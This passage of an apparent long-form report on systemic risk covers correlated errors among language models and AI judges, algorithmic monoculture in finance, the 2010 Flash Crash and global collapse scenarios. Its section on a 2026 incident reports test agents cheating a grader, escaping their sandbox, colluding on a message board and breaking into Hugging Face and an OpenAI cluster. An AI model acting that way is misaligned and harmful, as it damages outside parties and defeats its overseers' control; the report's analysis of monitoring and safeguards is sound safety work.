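In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Above 84%, the algorithm leaves both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates the trap, provided two conditions hold. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when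 the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that small losses may be common. It derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare, though it leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture. Both papers measure the average quality of hires, but systemic risk depends more on how many decisions go wrong at the same time.

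### Why a second opinion may add little

Organisations can guard against a model's errors by asking several models and taking the majority answer. If five models each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from one shared cause, such as the same false claim in their training data, all five are wrong together on 5% of questions, and the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding more models that share this cause can't bring the error rate below 5%.

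Researchers often measure shared error by its correlation, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example it is about 0.47. By a standard formula, n models with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. The five models in the example are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only about 2.1. The formula describes how much evidence the votes contain, and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

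### How often models make the same mistake

Language models, which produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same errors far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

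Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. Shared failure still exceeded chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Because the correction is based on language models, it may also remove mistakes that nearly all of them share.

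Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as AI judges, which assess the output of other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 cases and were right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right in only 93.3% of cases. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, although the models come from three different companies.

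Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined models that interpret images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which ten copies of one model bet on events, and together the copies predicted no better than one alone. The studies don't all use the same formula, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

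| Group | Number of models | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from three leading companies | 3 | 1.4 |
| Smaller judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) | 10 | 3.5 |
| Models that interpret images | 17 | 2.9 |
| Forecasting models | 3 | 1.3 |
| Copies of one model in a simulated market | 10 | 1.4 |

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among the models could have got those problems right.

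That result rests on only 17 problems. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure, because every model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of 15 small models on estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in that test's key as possible mistakes, but these were not the main source of the shared error.

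Shared errors also distort the grades models give each other, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark it as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

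Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models are more similar to good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They did not show that similarity causes the higher grades, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

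### Does similarity grow with capability?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and complete agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder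 questions raised similarity only slightly, so they probably don't explain the trend.

Hossain and colleagues' results are less uniform. Their three leading judges had an error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller models on the same cases. In a second test, on safety, the leading judges' advantage in accuracy was much smaller, but their error correlation was 0.60. Three of Google's Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32 in that test, close to the smaller models' 0.29. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in correlation.

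However, two capable models can evidently fail in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated from the desired ones on 62 tasks. The deviations were almost uncorrelated (0.12) between Claude and Gemini, which the paper classes as a high-fidelity pair, but had an average correlation of 0.90 within a cluster of other models.

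Researchers don't know why models share so many errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes them to training that fits models to people's preferences. When Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models this way, the correlation in errors fell slightly, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

### Banks and funds that use the same models

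Shared errors can do more harm in finance than on a test, because each firm's trades change prices for the others. Suppose 20 funds each use a model that wrongly signals "sell" on one day in 20. If the errors are independent, an average of one fund sells by mistake each day, and ten or more do so on the same day less than once in ten million days. If all the funds use the same model, all 20 sell by mistake on one day in 20. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, but 20 funds selling at once could start a fire sale.

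This worry is older than today's chatbots. Gary Gensler, who later headed the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey warned about it in 2020. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that in the financial crisis "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (December 2025), a report by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), considers whether features of AI could create or amplify systemic risk. The ESRB is an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. The report warns about what might happen and recommends a measured response, which the ESRB says could include changes to prudential regulation, the rules that keep financial firms sound.

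The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, also treats AI as a growing threat. Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters that the Bank was concerned about high share prices, heavy borrowing by investors and AI companies, and cyberattacks. A fall in AI shares could hurt many investors at once because they own the same shares, rather than because they use the same models. CeFPro Connect, a trade publication, adds that AI may encourage banks to rely on similar models and data, and so to behave alike under stress. That appears to be its own comment rather than the Bank's.

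In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) makes the stronger claim that US banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled". The study covers 809 financial institutions and counts an institution as using generative AI if its regulatory filings mention the technology. Profitability tended to be higher at banks whose peers had adopted AI. This doesn't show that the banks' models made the same decisions, because banks may have learned from one another, as Kikuchi also suggests. Testing the claim would require comparing different banks' decisions about similar customers or trades.

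Researchers have demonstrated that models share errors on tests, but they have only warned that such errors could destabilise a market. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes a similar gap in forecasting, calling the monoculture "built but not yet activated". Its models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, but people could still turn to human forecasters, who were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. The danger would grow if human forecasters came to rely on the models too.

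### What European and British law covers

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly than financial regulators do. It applies the term to general-purpose models that have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they are at least as capable as the most advanced models, and whose effects could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An annex lists other criteria, including how many businesses use the model.

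*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects that systemic risk depends on how parts interact as well as on what each part can do. A small model built into critical infrastructure could escape the Act's systemic-risk rules, while a powerful model that few organisations rely on could fall under them. The paper also calls for regulators to consider failures in which several different models go wrong together. The test results support this, because a regulator who only counted suppliers would wrongly treat GPT, Claude and Grok as three independent judges.

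Rules on critical technology suppliers are instead based on how much other firms depend on a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and Britain's critical third parties regime let financial authorities directly supervise a technology company if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. The computing power behind its models does not matter, so a company that supplied a modest credit model to most banks could qualify. But these rules mainly cover outages, cyberattacks and data security. If the credit model stayed online but gave every bank the same wrong answer, it is unclear whether either set of rules would treat this as a failure.

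Ordinary financial regulation makes each bank responsible for the tools it uses. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this assumes a bank understands and controls those tools. A bank may be using a model whose weaknesses only the developer knows, and the developer may not know how the bank will use it. The paper proposes keeping the bank primarily responsible while also regulating its suppliers. Even a bank that understood its own model perfectly would have trouble finding out how many competitors used the same one, but a regulator could collect that information from all of them.

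### The case for one well-tested model

A shared model has an advantage over separate ones because all its users can benefit from the same tests and repairs. If 100 banks each spend £1 million testing their own model, they could instead spend £100 million testing a shared one, and a flaw that one bank discovered could be fixed for all of them.

A majority vote among many models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

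Employers can also agree because they all rank applicants accurately. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy. Each employer chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen interviewees at random. But if every employer had ranked the applicants perfectly, all 20 would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interviews.

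The argument for a shared model depends on somebody noticing its mistakes. Banks that share a model lose one way of doing this, because a disagreement between different models shows that at least one is wrong. Some mistakes also leave no evidence, since a reliable borrower whom every bank refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. A faulty repair could also harm every user at once, as CrowdStrike's update did, unless the supplier releases it in stages.

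Banks could use a shared model for most decisions and check some of them by a different method. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring which errors models share on a small set of cases with trusted answers, about 100 in their tests. They also found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading and smaller models, so a smaller model may catch mistakes that a second leading model would miss. Letting the smaller models vote is less useful because they make more mistakes. Six leading models and five smaller ones voting together were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A smaller model may be more useful for flagging doubtful cases for a person to review.

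## Automated agents acting on each other: the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Two AI models with the same flaw can make the same mistake without interacting. When automated systems also respond to one another, a mistake by one can change what the others do. On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove US share prices down by several per cent within minutes, and prices recovered almost as fast. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps with limited human direction. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together.

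### Twenty minutes of selling

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company left the selling to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

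The program finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, because people placed some orders by hand and the programs they used took the price into account. That comparison and most of the times and figures below come from the September 2010 joint report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
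|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
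| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency firms use fast programs to buy and sell within seconds, and rarely hold much for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that these firms traded in the same pattern during the collapse as before it. But the fund company was selling more than 20 times as many contracts as these firms had been willing to hold. Somebody else had to buy the rest, and the firms passed contracts among themselves while the price fell.

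Other buyers were leaving, and just before the pause, the standing offers to buy E-minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of their value that morning. The selling also spread to individual shares, because traders who normally profit from price gaps between the two markets bought cheap E-minis and sold shares. Many firms that usually stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far. Each stop protected the firm, much as a protective trip protects a power plant, but left the market with fewer buyers.

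Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes the result as an "evaporation of liquidity". Liquidity is the ease of selling something without moving its price. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected to be used. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier.

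### How resold contracts sped up the selling

The sell program sold faster when trading volume was higher. This is usually reasonable, because high volume tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so the program's own sales helped raise the volume, which in turn sped up its selling.

Suppose other business produces a volume of 30,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so each contract sold leads to another 0.09 × m sales a minute later. This number works like a branching ratio. Starting from 2,700 sales in the first minute, the program behaves as follows:

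| Times each contract changes hands | Fastest selling, contracts per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,000 | 25 minutes |
| 5 | about 4,900 | 16 minutes |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 8 minutes |

If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the ratio exceeds 1, and selling would keep accelerating until the program ran out of contracts. These numbers are invented, and the real market was less regular, but they show how a program that sells a fixed 9% of trading volume can sell much faster even when no more people want to buy. A minimum price would have broken the loop by stopping the program once the market fell too far.

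### The dispute over the large order

In their report, the regulators said the fund company's order triggered the crash. CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It added that the company had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again.

CME's percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If high-frequency firms resell one contract ten times, volume rises by ten contracts, but the number of contracts that need a lasting buyer doesn't change. The timing of the program's sales is better evidence. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 during the recovery, so similar selling did little damage once buyers had returned.

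Other sellers were also putting the market under strain. Prices had been falling for hours as investors worried about Greek government debt. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, published after the regulators' first report in May 2010, says that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. He pleaded guilty the next year, which established that he had manipulated the market but not how much of that afternoon's fall he caused.

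Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) also changed how they described the high-frequency firms in *The Flash Crash*. A 2014 version states that these firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by getting their trades in ahead of slower traders. The abstract of the later version reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. Both descriptions fit the events, because a trading pattern that is harmless on a quiet day can make things worse when a very large seller arrives.

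The order probably started the steep fall, but it could do so only in a market where the usual buyers held little and were programmed to leave. A slower sale of the same size might have passed unnoticed, as the earlier one had.

### Hundreds of agents and one target

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

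Two accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

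Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the software flaw the agent was supposed to use could not produce the required result. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the resulting message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

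The agents did most of this work to cheat on the test. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic grader would also check how they got them. So they looked for information about the grader, and Hugging Face seemed a possible source. About 700 agents joined the attack on it.

METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

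| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail. It found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but that this very rarely stopped them. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the grader.

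The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also reached limited internal data. None of this could have improved their results, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its answer.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. By then, agents had also gained full administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected. The incident was a serious security breach at two companies, and it is included here because of how the behaviour spread, although it did not make a large part of any wider system fail.

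### Cascade or common cause?

The agents in the attack had a great deal in common before they began communicating. About 95% were copies of one research model, and METR found that nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computers had both become more common as training went on. Some of this probing had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

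They also faced the same obstacle. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

The strongest evidence for a common cause is that message boards arose more than once. Agents had used an earlier board in May and June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July while repairing the affected service. Two days later there were two new boards. The agent that started the main one did not know about the other, which was about five hours older. A single chance discovery that spread from agent to agent would not explain this.

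Other evidence points to a cascade. On 11 July, one agent posted a working method for getting data out of Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, mostly within hours. OpenAI describes an agent that had rejected unauthorised harm to outside systems in its reasoning, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR judged that the group reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

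The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three, and many more arrived when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. This pattern does not look like a simple chain reaction, in which each agent recruits a few others. The jump on 11 July resembles a broadcast, since hundreds of agents could read the same post. A single voltage dip in Virginia reached many data centres in a similar way, but on the board the signal came from one of the agents.

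Both mechanisms were probably necessary. The training and the impossible tasks explain why so many agents were looking for a way to cheat, and the messages explain why hundreds of them chose the same company on the same day. If the agents had been unable to communicate, some would still have broken rules, but most would probably not have reached Hugging Face.

Researchers could test this by running the same agents on the same tasks with all communication blocked and counting how many attacked anything outside the test. Any that did would point to a common cause. To measure the spread, researchers could show a post about a discovery to a random half of the agents and compare how many in each half joined an attack. The difference would show how many agents joined because of the post. Adding another developer's agents to the board would show whether only models trained alike respond to such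 posts.

OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and METR could not run it even during the investigation. The transcripts are a partial substitute, because the investigators could trace almost every message to the agent that wrote it. Researchers could use them to check what each agent had read just before it joined. Such a study should not rely only on AI to read the transcripts. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

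### Experiments with groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures of this kind into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people did not want them to.

The Hugging Face break-in was mainly collusion, but it also involved some miscoordination, because agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The Flash Crash is harder to classify, because the trading firms were neither cooperating nor trying to harm one another. It fits better under "destabilising dynamics", one of the report's seven risk factors, which covers feedback between agents. Another factor, "network effects", includes both errors that spread between agents and errors that similar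 agents have in common.

Controlled experiments have mostly used far fewer agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds. The groups still settled on a single name, and sometimes showed a preference for certain names that agents did not show when tested alone. A minority that always chose another name could sometimes convert the whole group, though the size it needed varied widely between models.

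*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, simulated a market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If real buyers delegated their shopping to such agents, sellers would have a strong incentive to remove delays, including those that give people time to check what their systems are doing.

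In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, across 180 configurations. Agents working in parallel without checking one another amplified errors 17.2 times by the paper's measure, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent reviewed the work. More communication can reduce errors if it includes checking. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in reviewed and criticised one another's plans, but mostly to make the attack work.

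A small experiment can miss a danger that depends on the number of agents. Suppose each post about a new way of cheating persuades 1% of the agents that read it, and each new recruit writes a post of its own. In a group of 10, each post recruits 0.09 others on average, and the behaviour dies out. In a group of 500 of the same agents, each post recruits about 5, and the behaviour spreads to almost all of them.

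Simulations can also exaggerate risks because their agents usually have only a narrow task and no person who can step in. Even the Hugging Face incident, despite its scale and real victim, happened in a test with safeguards removed and many impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding computers during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Even then, a firm running a hundred times as many agents could see about as many attempts as before. The experiments are better evidence of which mechanisms are possible than of how often they will occur.

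### Pauses, limits and monitoring

The five-second pause in 2010 worked because the shortage of buyers was temporary. The pause gave trading programs time to place new orders and let some of the pressure to sell ease. But it applied only to the E-mini, and many of the strangest share prices came afterwards, on exchanges that were still open.

Regulators responded by introducing pauses for individual shares, and later price bands outside which a share cannot trade. These rules caused problems on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund that holds hundreds of shares is hard to price when some of them are not trading, so traders who would normally have bought cheap funds held back. China had worse problems with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that closed the stock market for the day after a fall of 7%. The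 rule took effect twice in its first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the market could close. The authorities then suspended it.

Something like a pause also happened, apparently by accident, during the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Within hours, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone, and activity fell sharply. But the messages remained on the board, and after 13 July a later group of agents found them and adopted techniques the first group had developed. A pause in trading lets old orders expire, but stopping agents is less effective if later agents can read their messages.

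Rate limits slow the feedback without stopping the system. The 2010 program could have had a maximum number of contracts per minute or a minimum price. For AI agents, a developer can limit how many run at once, how long each one works and how many requests it sends. OpenAI found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to take part in the message board. But people often want agents for long, difficult tasks, and a limit strict enough to prevent trouble could make the agents much less useful.

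Giving each group of agents its own copy of a shared service would address the spread more directly, by limiting how far a message could travel. The agents at OpenAI had separate virtual computers but installed software through the same service, which they used as a message board. Separate copies would not remove the common cause, as agents showed on 6–8 July by rebuilding the board within two days of losing it. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training to reward agents for reporting an impossible task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

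Monitoring each agent separately can miss behaviour that is suspicious only in combination. Suppose one agent in 100 normally has a reason to contact a particular company, so about five in a group of 533 would. If 500 of them contact it on one afternoon, each connection may still look ordinary, but the total is clearly abnormal. Groups of agents therefore need a monitor that counts connections across the whole group, just as a stock exchange watches the whole market as well as each trader.

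In this case, watching individual agents might have been enough. OpenAI had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June they traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

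OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute limit would probably have been fast enough on 11 July 2026, when about eleven hours passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers and the first time agents ran their own code there. It would have been far too slow in 2010, when the E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes. OpenAI eventually wants automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which would be quicker than any person, but one false alarm could stop many agents doing useful work at the same time.

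## Scenarios of global collapse

In the failures described so far, people making repairs could draw on something that still worked. France and Morocco supplied power to restart the Spanish grid, central banks lent to firms that were short of cash, and Japanese manufacturers used their inventories while they looked for new suppliers. In a global collapse, such outside help and reserves would run out.

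An outage could cause global collapse only if it spread across continents, outlasted stocks of food and fuel, and damaged the means of repair, such as the factories that make spare parts. If those means survived, crews would restore service as they do after other outages.

Food stocks give a rough idea of how long people could survive a disruption to food production. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stocks would last just under a year if all food production stopped, and about six months in Africa and parts of Asia. Most disasters would stop only part of production. Stocks that could feed everyone for six months could cover a 40% shortfall for 15 months if people could move the food to where it was needed.

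*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people, as a rough marker for a global catastrophe. It treats the worldwide collapse of society as one form of global catastrophe. The paper also notes that early research often studied only the hazard, such as an asteroid, and neglected how the world's connected systems would respond.

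### Can the damage be unlimited?

In his 2013 article, Helbing's remark that a cascade could do "practically unbounded" damage means that the damage is unbounded "in principle" as the number of parts in the network goes to infinity. Real networks are finite, so the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a network's size can limit the damage even when the size of the first failure does not.

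The average size of a cascade still depends heavily on the size of the network. Suppose the chance that a cascade exceeds x failures is 1/√x. The average cascade is then about 200 failures in a network of 10,000 parts and about 2,000 in a network of a million, so records from the smaller network would be a poor guide to the larger one. Helbing assumes cascades of this kind rather than measuring them, and he only asks whether humanity has built a "global time bomb".

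His point about repair is stronger. A cascade is much easier to stop early than late, as in his simulated network, which collapsed once the money for repairs ran out. But his argument doesn't show that any existing network connects everything a society needs closely enough for one cascade to destroy it all.

### From failed banks to idle factories

In *Trade Off*, the physicist Korowicz (2012) describes a more specific scenario, in which the euro breaks up and banks fail in many countries. Trade depends on solvent buyers, sound money and banks that pass on payments, so goods stop moving. Factories that keep little stock run out of parts, and so do their customers. The halt in production then deepens the financial crisis.

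Korowicz expects a food crisis within days in the countries directly affected. Production failures would begin spreading around the world within a week, exponentially at first, and the damage could become irreversible in as little as three weeks.

Some evidence supports the links in this chain. World trade fell by about 12% in 2009, and VoxEU, an economics website, describes how banks and the wider economy weakened each other, which badly harmed the financing of trade. A model from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, covers the path from production back to banks. In this model, links between banks amplify the financial risk posed by individual firms by 12–28%. That increase is modest, but the model covers only one part of the loop.

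Korowicz's three-week timetable has much less support. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers, but no food crisis followed. In Ireland, a strike closed the main banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting one another's cheques. Neither case fully tests the timetable, because Greeks could still pay by card at home, the rest of the euro area was working normally, and Irish shopkeepers often knew their customers. But people in both countries found substitutes for normal banking, and the timetable allows little time for that.

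Korowicz also thought that world oil production was probably at its peak and that affordable supplies would begin to decline within a few years, which would undermine the credit that banks depend on. World oil output was higher in 2019 than in 2012. The failure of that forecast removes one of his two reasons for expecting a financial breakdown soon, but it doesn't refute the mechanism he described.

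### Several crises at the same time

In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) expect future global crises to come from several systems failing together. In their account, stresses build up slowly in separate systems until each system can no longer cope. Triggers then start crises in several systems at about the same time, and the crises combine and spread.

Crises can coincide because one makes another more likely. If a food crisis and a financial crisis each had a 5% chance of starting in any year, and were independent, both would start in the same year about once in 400 years. If a financial crisis raised the chance of a food crisis that year to 30%, both would start in the same year about once in 67 years.

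Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is 2008, when the price of oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in six months. They suggest that petrol at $4 a gallon made distant American suburbs unaffordable in June, and that the resulting mortgage defaults may have set off the global crisis. But June is too late for a trigger, because house prices had been falling since 2006 and Bear Stearns had lost its funding in March. Expensive fuel may well have made the crisis worse, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered it.

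More importantly, they argue that societies used to rebuild with resources from places a crisis had not reached, and that such places are becoming harder to find in a single, tightly coupled world economy. The financial crisis is an awkward example of this, because central banks in the affected countries halted it with trillions of dollars of new money. The claim is more convincing for physical goods such as grain and transformers, which nobody can create during a crisis the way central banks create money.

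Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that crises also lead people to innovate and adapt. They describe the present century as a race between worsening problems and a growing ability to solve them, and do not claim to know the outcome.

### Does progress make the world more fragile?

Manheim proposes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

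He starts with systems that fail if any one part fails. If such a system has 100 independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, it has a 63% chance of failing. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, which many other farms need too. As in Elliott and colleagues' model of supply networks, firms spend too little on reliability. They still spend enough to make failures rare, so people may build several more layers of technology on top of a weakness before discovering it.

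For fragile parts to cause a collapse, failures would have to spread or share a cause, and people would have to be unable to go back to simpler technology. Manheim concedes that the risk is "likely not yet critical" and that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. He adds that such designs protect only against faults that somebody expected, a limit that Amazon's 2025 outage illustrates well.

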